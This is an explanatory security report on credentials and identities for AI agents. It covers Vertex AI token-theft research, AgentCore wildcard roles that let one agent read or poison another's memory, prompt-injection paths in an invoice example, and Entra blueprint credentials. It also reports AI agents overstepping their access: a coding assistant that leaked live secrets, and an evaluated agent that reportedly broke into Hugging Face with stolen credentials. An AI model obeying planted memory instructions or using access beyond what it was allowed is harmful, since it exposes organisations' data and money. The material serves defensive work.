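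Most organisations (59%, according to Greene) rotate fewer than half of these identities' credentials each quarter. Another 15% don't know their rate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. SANS reports that 92% "fail to rotate the majority" every 90 days, but that figure appears to include everyone except the 8% who rotate more than three-quarters. If all these answers come from one question, about 18% of organisations rotate between half and three-quarters, and SANS has counted them among the failures. The usual reason for not rotating credentials, according to SANS, is fear of breaking the service accounts.

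SANS found that 73% of organisations were deploying "agentic AI or automations that require credentials". That wording also covers scheduled scripts, so the figure doesn't measure the use of AI agents alone. No single safeguard, such as human approval, audit trails or sandboxing, was in use at more than 40% of organisations.

Sophos commissioned a larger survey from the research firm Vanson Bourne, which in early 2026 interviewed 5,000 IT and security decision-makers in 17 countries, at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. 71% said yes when asked whether they had experienced "any identity-related security breaches in the past 12 months". The question covers people's accounts as well as software's. Most of those who said yes also said they had stopped their most significant attack before it did damage.

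Of the 510 organisations that had failed to stop their most significant attack, 207 (41%) told Sophos that weak management of non-human identities was a cause. Sophos highlights this as 41% of identity breaches, but it asked only those 510 organisations about causes. The 207 are about 6% of the 3,545 organisations that reported a breach, and nobody knows how the rest would have answered. Respondents could select several causes and chose two on average. The most common was an employee being tricked into giving up credentials, at 43%.

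Among the 207, 36% said attackers had diverted payments, compared with 28% of all 510. This fits the idea that software identities give attackers a good way to steal money, although the survey doesn't show how much of the gap is due to weak identity management and how much to other differences between the organisations.

Sophos and SANS asked different questions about rotation, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In the Sophos survey, about 72% of organisations said they "rotate/audit" service accounts and other non-human identities at least quarterly, and 34% at least weekly. Those figures can include organisations that review their accounts but never change a key. SANS asked what share of credentials organisations replace, which is closer to what matters to a thief holding an old one.

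### Why the ratios of machines to people vary

Published estimates of the number of non-human identities per human identity range from about 10 to nearly 500. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* reports 82, based on a survey of 2,600 security decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million identities that found 144. Obsidian Security reports more than 100 in many companies and close to 500 in some sectors, according to ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense*. CyberArk and Obsidian sell products for managing these identities, so high estimates help their business.

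Much of the spread probably comes from what each study counts. Obsidian includes API keys and certificates, which are credentials rather than identities, and one service account can have several. A hypothetical company with 100 employees and 1,000 service accounts has a ratio of 10 to 1. If each account has three keys and a certificate, counting those too raises the ratio to 50 to 1. If the company also issues a short-lived certificate to every running copy of every program, and 45,000 are valid at once, counting them raises the ratio to 500 to 1 with the same staff and software.

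The ratio also depends on which companies a study covers. A business that runs everything in the cloud as hundreds of small programs needs far more identities than one with a few large applications. Studies also use different methods, and an automated inventory can find forgotten accounts that a manager answering a survey doesn't know about. Finally, some studies count only employees as human identities, while others include contractors and customers.

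The ratio is therefore a poor measure of danger. Giving each component of the invoice system its own account raises the company's count from one to six but makes each account less useful to a thief. A high ratio does mean that keeping track of owners, permissions and expiry dates is so much work that few companies could do it by hand.

### Where the OWASP lists place the risk

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has two lists that cover these identities. Its list for AI agent applications, released on 9 December 2025, had more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). OWASP ranks "Identity and Privilege Abuse" third on that list, behind attacks that change an agent's goal and misuse of the agent's tools. Insecure communication between agents, which includes forged messages, is seventh.

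The three highest entries in the OWASP list overlap a good deal in practice. An injected instruction changes the agent's goal, the agent then misuses a tool, and the tool accepts the call because the agent's identity has permission. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, write that the listed risks "are not theoretical". Their announcement gives an example for six of the ten entries, but not for identity abuse or insecure communication between agents.

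The other list, from earlier in 2025, covers non-human identities of every kind. Most of the weaknesses described above have an entry.

| Weakness | Closest entry |
|---|---|
| Missing owners | 1. Improper Offboarding |
| Trust in another company's product | 3. Vulnerable Third-Party NHI |
| Standing permissions | 5. Overprivileged NHI |
| Long-lived secrets | 7. Long-Lived Secrets |
| Shared use | 9. NHI Reuse |
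| No second factor | None; entry 4, Insecure Authentication, covers weak or obsolete methods |
| Weak monitoring | None |

Drift fits the third entry in the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10. Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?* describes this entry as the exposure of credentials granted to a third-party tool when an attacker compromises the tool's vendor.

The order of this list reflects expert judgement. Skverer (2025), in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*, explains that contributors scored each risk on how easily an attacker can exploit it, how much damage it can do, how common it is and how hard it is to detect. They drew on data about real breaches as well as their own experience. The contributors Skverer names work at Astrix Security, Palo Alto, Torch Security, Snyk and Orca, all security companies. Contributors scored damage by the worst case, and ease of attack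 on the assumption that the weakness is already present and the attacker is skilled. A company with no third-party integrations but many forgotten accounts should therefore set its own priorities instead of working down the list.

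## How do attackers get hold of the credentials?

The Drift attackers took tokens that a supplier was storing for its customers. Attackers also find credentials in code, configuration files and logs, take them from running components, or use an administrator's permissions to issue new ones. These routes require different initial access, and different controls block them.

| Where the credential comes from | What the attacker needs first | Main control |
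|---|---|---|
| Code, configuration files and logs | Permission to read the file, or just an internet connection if the file is public | Keep long-lived secrets out of files, and revoke any that leak |
| The running component | A way to run code inside the component or on its machine | Restrict who can change the component, and keep untrusted code away from the metadata service and token files |
| The power to issue credentials | Permission to add a credential to an identity or to impersonate it | Give this permission to very few people, and check every new credential |
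| A supplier that stores tokens | Access to the supplier's systems | The customer cannot close this route, but can limit what each token allows and revoke it quickly |

### Code, configuration files and logs

Programmers were pasting keys into code long before AI agents existed. *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a count by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. It found 29 million on the code-sharing site that year, 34% more than the year before. Code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at twice the baseline rate. AI assistants may not be the only cause, because inexperienced developers probably rely on them most and would make more of these mistakes anyway.

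AI agents also save secrets in files that developers may not think to check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a new kind of command. If the developer chooses "allow always", Claude Code writes the exact command to a hidden file, as TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) explains. If the command contains a database password, so does the file, and publishing the whole project also publishes the password.

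Apiiro, a security vendor, searched public GitHub repositories for such leaks and found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords and API keys, according to Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the file of saved approvals and 1,160 in a shared settings file, saved chat transcripts and the repositories' history. Those add up to only 2,282, so the two outlets are probably counting differently. A password deleted from the current version of a file remains in the repository's history, so the only reliable remedy is to revoke it.

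Some developers give the agent a key on purpose. Many coding agents read an instruction file that explains how to work on a project. The security vendor Radware searched these files for live credentials and found production database passwords and keys for the payment service Stripe, among others. According to Radware's *The New .env*, in two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. Radware concludes that developers paste in a key to get the agent working, even when they are careful elsewhere.

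An agent that can read the rest of the computer can find secrets even when they are kept out of the project's files. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, and exposed live ones. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, and it later reported leaking production passwords and tokens for HR systems. TechRadar published the account in November 2026 and tagged it with the name of NordLayer, a security vendor, so it may have come from a company with a product to sell.

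No attacker had to trick this assistant. Anything a coding assistant reads can be sent to its model, and may also be saved in a transcript like those Apiiro found on GitHub. Warning the assistant does little good if it won't remember the warning in the next session. Running it in an environment that contains no production passwords is a better remedy.

Error pages can also leak environment variables. The security firm SRLabs tested a live AI agent whose developers had left a debugging setting on. A request that needed no login produced an error page listing the environment variables, which included an administrator's credentials. Those credentials opened an administration panel that displayed working OAuth tokens, and the tokens gave access to the profiles of millions of current and former employees. SRLabs says each step required essentially no skill.

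To read a private repository or log, an attacker needs an account with access, but many employees and contractors have one. Scanning tools can catch some secrets before anyone publishes them. A company can do better by giving components short-lived tokens at runtime, so developers have no lasting secret to paste into a file.

### Tokens from a running component

Code that runs in the same environment as a component can often get the component's token. Two groups of researchers, both at companies that sell security products, demonstrated this on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI systems.

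The demonstrations involve two Vertex AI services. Agent Engine runs agents written by customers. Ray on Vertex AI uses the open-source library Ray to spread large computing jobs over a cluster of machines. When the researchers tested them, both services ran customers' code on machines that had a service agent attached by default.

### XM Cyber's two attacks

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, published their work for XM Cyber in January. Their attack on Agent Engine requires permission to update an existing agent. Agents can have tools written in Python, and a tool can contain any code its developer wants. The attack has three steps:

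1. The attacker updates the agent with a tool that contains hidden code. Shparaga and Hasson hid theirs in an ordinary currency conversion tool.
2. The attacker or a legitimate user asks the agent something that makes it call the tool. The hidden code then gives the attacker control of the machine.
3. From that machine, the attacker requests the service agent's token from the metadata service.

An update normally requires a storage bucket to hold the new code, but Shparaga and Hasson found that a public bucket from any account would do. The attacker therefore needs no storage permissions in the victim's project. With the stolen token, however, the attacker could list and read the project's storage buckets, and read all the chat sessions and the agents' memories. The service agent's permissions covered every operation on those memories, so the attacker could presumably change them too.

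The Ray attack required even less access. It worked for anyone with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only, if the project had a Ray cluster. Google's web console showed these users a link that opened a command line on the cluster's main machine with root access, meaning full control. From there they could request the token of the machine's service agent. With it, they could read and write data in storage, logs and BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets.

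The Ray service agent's role also included permissions to get tokens for service accounts and to sign data on their behalf, which might have let an attacker take over other identities. But when Shparaga and Hasson tried the token, Google Cloud blocked them because its scope did not cover IAM operations.

Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to consider changes. Both defaults were still in place when XM Cyber published the work. Google has a reasonable case on Agent Engine, because anyone who can change a program's code can generally make it misuse its own permissions. The Ray behaviour is harder to defend, because an administrator who gives a colleague a role called Viewer has no reason to expect that the colleague can change the company's data.

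Shparaga and Hasson advise companies to restrict permission to update agents, limit Ray cluster access to people who need to run jobs there, and turn on Google's threat detection for Agent Engine. In the invoice system, anyone who can update the payments agent should be treated as able to schedule payments, even if their own account can't access the accounting software.

### Unit 42's malicious agent

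*Double Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes tests on the same Agent Engine service agent. Unit 42 deployed a new agent rather than updating an existing one, and gave it a tool that requested the service agent's token and returned it whenever somebody called the new agent. A real attacker would need permission to deploy an agent in the victim's project, or would have to persuade a developer there to deploy a malicious one.

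With the token, the researchers could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. A separate study by Shparaga and Hasson lists the same four storage permissions for this service agent. None of them allows changing or deleting files.

The token also gave access to some of Google's own systems. The researchers downloaded container images, which are packaged copies of the software behind Agent Engine, from private repositories and saw the names of other images they hadn't known about. An ordinary customer account could not open those repositories, which confirmed that the access came from the service agent. In the Google-managed project where the agent ran, the researchers found deployment files that named some of Google's internal projects and storage buckets.

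Several attempts or possible next steps ran into limits:

- The researchers tried to open a restricted Google bucket named in the deployment files, but the service agent had no permission to read it.
- The token's scopes were broad enough to include Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but by default the service agent lacked the permissions it also needed to read a company's Workspace data.
- Google confirmed that separate controls prevent the service agent from changing production images. Without those controls, an attacker might have been able to put malicious code into software that other customers run.

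In Google Cloud, a token needs both the right scope and the right permission to access a resource. In each of the two studies, only one of these limits blocked access. On the Ray cluster, the service agent had permission to get other accounts' tokens, but the scope was too narrow. In Unit 42's test, the scopes covered Workspace, but the service agent lacked permission. Customers could not narrow those scopes, so an administrator who later gave the service agent access to Workspace would have removed the remaining barrier.

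Unit 42 also suggested that an attacker could alter the file containing the agent's code so that malicious code would run whenever the agent loaded the file, but did not test this.

After Unit 42 reported its findings, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also changed the deployment process, so the code that Unit 42 published may no longer work. Google mainly advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account and grant it only the permissions the agent needs. An attacker who gets code into the agent can still take that account's token, but cannot use it to read unrelated storage buckets. Customers can also avoid the shared default by using Google's newer Agent Identity.

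Neither Agent Engine attack used prompt injection. The malicious instructions were in the agent's code, so the attacks would have worked however well the model resisted manipulation. Prompt injection could lead to the same result if an agent can run programs that its model writes. In the invoice system, hidden text in an invoice might cause the orchestrator to have the code sandbox run a program that requests a token. The company can prevent this by blocking the sandbox's access to the metadata service and not giving it a Kubernetes token file.

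### How outsiders get code into a component

The Vertex AI attacks work only if the attacker can already change or deploy an agent, or connect to a cluster. Outsiders without that access can get code into a component by tampering with software that developers install. A criminal group called TeamPCP has done this repeatedly in 2026. In March it poisoned LiteLLM, a gateway that programs use to call language models from different companies. It has since published altered copies of Model Context Protocol servers and put malicious code into GitHub repositories that AI coding assistants copy, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

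TeamPCP then uses malware to collect credentials from the computers that run this software. Its earlier program could break out of a container and interact with Kubernetes, while its newer one targets the automated systems that build and release software, which often hold credentials for publishing code and changing cloud services. The newer program also leaves files in hidden folders that AI coding tools use, where a developer may mistake them for ordinary settings. The group sells what it steals or works with extortion groups, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

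These intrusions make Unit 42's scenario more plausible. A developer who would never give a stranger permission to deploy an agent might still install a tool server written by someone they don't know. Companies can reduce the risk by reviewing packages before installing them, pinning package versions, and running new software without access to production credentials.

Attackers can also steal credentials by supplying data that causes a component to run their code. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processed data for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder gained wider control of the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them to reach several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials,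 began a wider rotation as a precaution, and advised users to replace their access tokens. The Record reported that OpenAI later said the intruder was an agent running on models OpenAI had been evaluating internally, and that it had used stolen credentials.

Fixing the flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets blocked the original way in, but did not revoke the credentials the intruder had already taken.

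### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026) describes a much faster theft. In the second quarter of 2026, a group that was apparently after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems. It then used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to build a team of agents, which scanned for vulnerable systems and stole thousands of third-party credentials.

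The group planned, built and carried out this campaign in less than six hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* counts those hours from after the first break-in, so the whole operation took longer. The agents managed the scans, fixed problems as they arose and switched between internet addresses without human help, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Because the agents ran on the victim's cloud systems, their traffic came from legitimate addresses and was harder to recognise as an attack.

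CyberInsider reported that Google considered the speed and independence of the agents new, but not the hacking techniques. The case therefore shows how quickly a small group can now exploit existing routes to credentials at many organisations. The stolen credentials may have included people's passwords as well as keys used by software, so little can be learned about service accounts from the total.

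Attackers have also automated what happens after a theft. Google separately found a server running a system called Recon, which could organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services, and check which ones still worked. Such automation gives owners less time to notice that a secret has leaked in a public file and revoke it.

As of September, Google had not seen criminals or state-backed hackers use a fully automated system to find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in its next report, in November, that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents.

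### The power to issue a credential

An attacker with enough administrative access can add a new credential to an application instead of finding an existing one, then use it to log in as the application. Many platforms allow an application to have several valid secrets or keys at once, so that its owner can introduce a new one before removing the old one. The application continues to work with its original secret, and replacing that secret does not remove the attacker's.

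Other permissions have a similar effect without creating a lasting secret. In Google Cloud, someone who can impersonate a service account can request a short-lived token for it whenever they want. In AWS, someone who can edit a role's trust policy can add themselves to it. In Kubernetes, someone who can deploy a Pod can usually choose any ServiceAccount in the same namespace and have the Pod read that account's token. In Microsoft Entra, adding a credential to a blueprint can affect every agent identity made from that blueprint.

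The Ray attack showed that a default role on an AI platform had this power, but Shparaga and Hasson do not report using it, which would have required getting past the token's narrow scope.

To issue a new credential for an identity, an attacker first has to compromise an administrator or a program with administrative permissions. Programs that deploy other programs are obvious targets because they may need to create identities and give them credentials. An agent that creates other agents may need similar permissions. Companies can reduce the risk by separating the permission to run a component from the permission to issue its credentials, and by requiring a second person to approve each new long-lived credential. If an unexpected credential appears on an identity, someone has to remove it and find out who added it, because an attacker who still has administrative access can issue another.

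### A supplier that stores tokens

If a company rents its accounting tool server from a supplier, the supplier may hold a token for the company's accounting software. An attacker who breaks into the supplier can take that token without attacking any of the company's own components, as happened to Drift's customers.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers using tokens from third-party software suppliers for large, silent data thefts in the second half of 2025. Compromised identities were involved in 83% of the compromises it covers. That figure also includes attacks on people, such as phone calls that trick employees into giving up access, so it does not show how often attackers used suppliers' tokens.

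A customer can't fix a supplier's security, but can limit what an attacker could do with a stolen token. The accounting tool server might need permission to schedule payments, but probably not to add suppliers or export the whole ledger. A similar limit contained the damage when Drift's email tokens were stolen. Customers should also disconnect products they no longer use, because a supplier may still hold a valid token for a product nobody has opened in a year.

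## What can one compromised identity do to the other components?

An attacker who controls one component, or has a copy of its credential, can send requests to the others under its identity. How much the attacker gains depends on what the other components will do for that identity and whether they rely on data it can change.

### Five kinds of abuse between components

The simplest abuse is posing as a trusted caller. An attacker who copies the payments agent's token can schedule payments through the accounting tool server. The server accepts the request because a bearer token does not prove who sent the request.

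A compromised component may also be able to pose as a user. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents, a caller with the right permission can name a user in a request header, and the agent can then fetch that user's OAuth tokens for outside services such as Slack. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, AgentCore does not check the name with an identity provider. An attacker who took over a web application that passes employees' questions to such an agent could therefore name any employee. AWS recommends identifying the user with a signed token instead, which AgentCore verifies.

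When a compromised identity invokes a more privileged agent, the result is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the agent in place of the compiler. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that an agent's access policy can name the roles that may invoke it. AgentCore's runtime does not check what an authorised caller asks for, and AWS leaves that check to the agent's developer. The agent then acts with its own role's permissions, whoever called it.

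AWS advises customers to give an agent no more privileges than the identities that can invoke it. The invoice system can't follow that advice without also giving the orchestrator permission to schedule payments, which would undo much of the benefit of separate accounts. It has to check each request instead, for instance by matching it to a purchase order.

An attacker with access to another agent's memory store can read that agent's past conversations and add false records. The store accepts a record from any writer with permission and has no way to check whether details such as a bank account number are correct. The agent that later reads the record will probably treat it as its own earlier work. A false memory can affect every later task until somebody deletes it, whereas instructions hidden in an email affect an agent only while the email is part of its input.

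An attacker can also run code under a different component's role. A code sandbox runs any program sent by a caller with permission to use it, including a harmful one. The program runs with the sandbox's permissions instead of the caller's. On AgentCore, it can also get the credentials of the sandbox's role from the metadata service. The attacker gains new permissions only if that role can do something the compromised component cannot.

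Finally, an attacker can copy another component's software image, which usually contains its program and configuration files. Cloud machines download images from a registry whenever they start a component, and any other identity with download permission can also retrieve them. Copying an image doesn't change the running system, but the files may contain credentials or other details that make the other kinds of abuse possible.

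### The AgentCore starter toolkit

In April 2026, Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* described a default configuration on AgentCore that allowed four of these abuses: invoking other agents, using their memories, running code under other roles and copying images. The configuration came from the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program for deploying agents. A single command could deploy an agent and create a place to run it, a memory store, an image repository and an IAM role.

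The role's permissions used wildcards (asterisks that match any name) where they could have named the agent's own resources. As a result, four of the permissions covered the whole AWS account.

| Permission | Resources it covered | What a compromised agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Download images | Every image repository | Copy the software of other agents and of unrelated programs |
| Use memory | Every memory store | Read or alter another agent's memory |
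| Use code interpreters, AgentCore's code sandboxes | Every code interpreter | Run code under the interpreter's role |
| Invoke agents | Every agent | Send requests to agents with more permissions |

Unit 42 called the result "Agent God Mode". A wildcard also covers resources created later. If a company deployed a test agent in March and a personnel agent in September, the test agent could read the personnel agent's memory even if no one had changed the test agent's role.

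One barrier to reading another agent's memory remained. A request had to include the memory store's identifier, which in Unit 42's example was the agent's name, the letters "mem" and ten characters that look random. An attacker could hardly guess it, but the permission to download images made guessing unnecessary:

1. From the compromised agent, the attacker uses its role to get a login token for the image registry.
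2. The attacker downloads the image of the agent they want to attack.
3. A text file of environment settings inside that image contains the identifier of the agent's memory store.
4. The attacker uses the identifier to read the conversation history or add false records to it.

Unit 42 published screenshots of the download and the recovered identifier, and described the later steps as things an attacker could do. The identifier was a weak barrier because programs routinely write identifiers into settings files and logs, where nobody treats them as secrets. Each permission looks less serious on its own. An administrator reviewing access to images might worry about stolen source code, but probably wouldn't expect a download to give access to customers' conversations.

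Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December, and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. It acknowledged that the generated roles do not follow least privilege and said they "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are "designed for development and testing purposes".

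The wildcards cover the whole AWS account, so if a company runs test and production agents in the same account, an attacker who takes over a test agent can reach the production agents, even if their own roles are narrow. Broad permissions make a new service easier to try, and AWS's answer is reasonable for a test agent in an account of its own. But a warning in the documentation doesn't help a developer who follows a quick-start guide and never reads the page on permissions.

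### Mitigant's reproduction

Mitigant, which sells software for simulating attacks on cloud systems, reproduced the attack in June 2026. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) describes the test, which used two agents in one AWS account. Mitigant gave the attacking agent the toolkit's broad role and then tried all four permissions against the other agent.

The attacking agent downloaded the victim's image and found the memory identifier in the same settings file. A single request then returned the victim's conversation history, which included API credentials, revenue figures, customer support conversations and identity verification data. Mitigant created the victim for the test, so these were presumably sample records, but real agents may well store similar information.

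The attacking agent then added a record containing an instruction for the victim to leak data in its future replies. AgentCore automatically turns some stored events into long-term memories. It did so with this one, so the instruction persisted into later sessions, and restarting the victim would not have removed it.

The other two permissions let the attacking agent send prompts directly to the victim and use every code interpreter in the account. Torkura notes that the attacker would still have to find an interpreter with a more powerful role.

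The test took about four minutes, most of it spent creating the agents, and the attack took less than one. AWS's default logs would have missed much of the attack. They record management operations, such as listing the agents in an account, but customers must turn on extra logging to see agents read memory, write to it or invoke one another. Even then, AWS hides the contents of each request, so an investigator can establish that one agent wrote to another's memory but not what it wrote.

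Mitigant's test confirms that the permissions are as dangerous as Unit 42 suggested. Mitigant ran the test on its own agents, and neither company reports a real intrusion that used these roles or estimates how many production agents have them. Torkura writes that the toolkit still "ships" the role, but Mitigant attached the role to the attacking agent during setup, so the test alone doesn't show what the toolkit was generating in June.

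### Whether the defaults have changed

AWS appears to have narrowed some of the defaults, but its documentation does not confirm this. By June 2026 it was directing new projects to the toolkit's replacement, the AgentCore CLI. The toolkit could still create roles automatically, according to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*. The example role on that page could download images from every repository, but had no permissions for other agents' memories, code interpreters or runtimes. The roles the toolkit generates may differ from this example, so it may have continued to grant all four kinds of access.

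In June, AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* similarly described the policies created by the replacement CLI as unsuitable for production because they grant broad access. By December, AWS had reworded the page to warn against using broad deployment permissions in production. The page's example role for an agent that runs from a container image still allows image downloads from every repository in the account. The example role for an agent deployed directly as code includes no image permissions.

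AWS also offers a library for developers who describe their cloud resources in code. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Construct Library*, it creates a role if the developer doesn't supply one, and by default that role seems to get access only to the repository that holds the agent's image. Version 1.0 of the CLI, released in October 2026, also builds its projects from an AWS code library. The *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* announce this change but don't list the permissions in the resulting roles.

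Customers have gained several ways to limit a role that is too broad, all of which they must configure themselves. Jinno, in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*, noticed in March 2026 that a memory store could have its own access policy, which can refuse roles other than its agent's. Since October, customers have been able to restrict each agent session to its own data, even when sessions share a role. In November, AWS added policies that limit access to AgentCore resources across a whole organisation.

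A company that used the toolkit before these changes should check its existing roles, because a new warning or tool doesn't change them. Each role keeps its permissions until someone edits or deletes it.

### Reach as a graph

The AgentCore attack combined permissions that looked less dangerous one at a time. To find such combinations, a security team can draw the system as a graph, in which each identity and each resource is a node and each permission is an arrow, or edge, from one node to another. The reach of a compromised node *c* is the set of all nodes that a path of arrows connects to it:

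*R(c)* = { *v* : a path of one or more arrows leads from *c* to *v* }

To find this set, the team marks every node that *c* points to, then every node those nodes point to, and so on until it finds no new nodes.

In the graph, an arrow runs from each identity to every component it can call and every resource it can read or write. Read permission counts because an attacker who controls the reader can see what the resource contains. The graph also needs an arrow from each resource back to each of its readers, because anyone who can change the resource can influence them. An attacker can follow this return arrow only after gaining the ability to change the resource, and a list of permissions doesn't show it.

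If a resource contains a credential, an arrow also leads from the resource to the identity the credential belongs to. The API credentials in the memory of Mitigant's victim would add such arrows, possibly to systems outside AWS.

The toolkit's default role produces a dense graph. If 20 agents in an account all have it, each can invoke the other 19, which gives 380 arrows between agents before counting memories, images and code interpreters. An attacker who compromises any one agent can reach all the others. The attacker can also reach everything that any code interpreter's role can access, so one interpreter with a powerful role increases the reach of all 20 agents.

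The team should base the arrows on the permissions in force, because a diagram of the intended design can omit some of them. For example, AWS recommends putting a gateway in front of an agent to control who can call it and to screen their requests. If another component also has permission to call the agent directly, the graph has an arrow that bypasses the gateway, and the gateway's checks don't apply to those calls.

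A simple graph shows the most an attacker might reach, but a path in it does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. Although the arrow from the compromised AgentCore agent to its victim's memory existed from the start, the attacker could use it only after getting the identifier from the image. The graph omits such conditions, and it represents full control of a component the same way as slight influence over it.

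### The document reader's reach

In the six-account version of the invoice system, the document reader has permission to use only two other nodes, the company mailbox and the memory store. Suppose a prompt injection in an invoice gives an attacker control of the reader. The table gives the shortest path from the reader to each of the other nodes, counting calls and stored data but not the replies that components send to their callers.

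| Steps from the document reader | Node | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company mailbox | Read any mail that the document reader may open |
| 1 | Memory store | Save false figures or a false bank account number |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Influence its comparison with earlier invoices |
| 2 | Code sandbox | Choose the line items it checks |
| 2 | Payments agent | Choose the amount and bank account number it uses |
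| 2 | Cloud storage | Put false records among those the memory store saves |
| 3 | Accounting tool server | Cause the payments agent to send it a false payment |
| 4 | Accounting software | Cause the tool server to enter that payment |

The accounting software is the most valuable target and the furthest away. The reader has no permission to use it, so an administrator who checked only the reader's direct permissions would conclude that the worst outcome was a leak of the company's mail. Tracing the whole path shows that the attacker can steal money.

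Each step along that path uses a legitimate permission. Matching the purchase order doesn't stop the theft if the attacker keeps the supplier and amount and changes only the bank account number. If the reader can also edit older records, the attacker can put the same false number on the supplier's earlier invoices, and the orchestrator will find no discrepancy when it compares them.

This path depends on the return arrow from the memory store to the payments agent. The document reader cannot call the payments agent, and the payments agent never calls it. They are connected only because the document reader writes a record that the payments agent trusts.

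If all six components shared one account, the attacker could reach all eight nodes in a single step. Separate accounts leave the same eight nodes within reach but limit what the attacker can do at each one. With the shared account, the attacker could export the ledger or schedule payments without an invoice. With six accounts, an attacker who controls only the document reader has to rely on the payments agent accepting false data, and the payment still has to match a purchase order. The company could block this theft by having the payments agent take bank account numbers from a supplier record that the document reader cannot change.

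## What happens when many agents depend on one credential?

Separate accounts protect the invoice system only if an attacker who takes over one component can't log in as the others. Some platforms give each agent its own account but authenticate a whole group with one credential. An attacker who steals that credential, or adds a second one beside it, can act as any agent in the group.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their identities, works this way. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* dates Agent ID's general release to 1 May 2026. Microsoft's agent products, Foundry and Copilot Studio, use it. In September 2026, Microsoft began moving older Copilot Studio agents to it automatically, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

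### Four objects built on older ones

Entra Agent ID adds four kinds of object to the directory, each an extension of an existing kind. A blueprint is a special application object that serves as the template for one type of agent and holds the credential for every agent of that type. When an administrator adds the blueprint to a tenant, Entra creates a blueprint principal there, a special service principal that creates and manages agents.

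An agent identity is also a special service principal. It represents one agent and has that agent's permissions. A service principal can't have a mailbox or join a Teams channel. If an agent needs to do either, its agent identity can also have an agent user, which is a special user account.

| Object | What it extends | How many | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Application object | One, in the publisher's tenant | Holds the credential |
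| Blueprint principal | Service principal | One per tenant | Creates agent identities |
| Agent identity | Service principal | Many per tenant | Acts as one agent |
| Agent user | User account | At most one per agent identity | Uses services that require a user account |

In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a sales assistant for several sales teams. Each team's assistant has its own agent identity, so an administrator can give the North American assistant different permissions from the South American one. Both still authenticate with the credential on their shared blueprint.

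Microsoft avoided building a directory from scratch by extending older objects, but this also brought in abilities that agents should not have. Semperis found that an agent identity inherits more than 40 properties from the ordinary service principal, including fields for passwords and certificates. Entra rejects attempts to fill in those fields on an agent identity, but the data model doesn't enforce this, so Microsoft has to add a check wherever a program can change a service principal. Agent users need similar checks on top of an account type that Microsoft designed for people.

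### From one credential to any agent's token

An agent identity has no credential of its own. A program that holds the blueprint's credential gets a token for the agent through two exchanges with Entra. Suppose the invoice company makes six agent identities from one blueprint, and the payments agent needs to call the accounting tool server:

1. The program sends Entra the blueprint's credential and names the payments agent. Entra returns an exchange token, which is useful only for the next step.
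2. The program presents the exchange token as the payments agent's credential and asks for access to the accounting tool server. Entra returns an access token with the payments agent as its subject.

According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, which covers agents acting for a user, Entra checks in the second exchange that the exchange token is bound to the blueprint and names the agent presenting it. An exchange token for the document reader therefore won't work for the payments agent. The program needs one more exchange to get a token for an agent user.

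But whoever holds the blueprint's credential chooses which agent to name in the first exchange. If the document reader holds the credential so that it can get its own tokens, an attacker who takes over the document reader can name the payments agent instead. Entra allows this because both agents belong to the blueprint. The resulting token passes all of the accounting tool server's checks.

With this arrangement, six accounts are hardly safer than one. The company could instead have a separate component make the exchanges and give each agent only its own access tokens. That component would need strong protection, because an attacker who took it over could act as all six agents.

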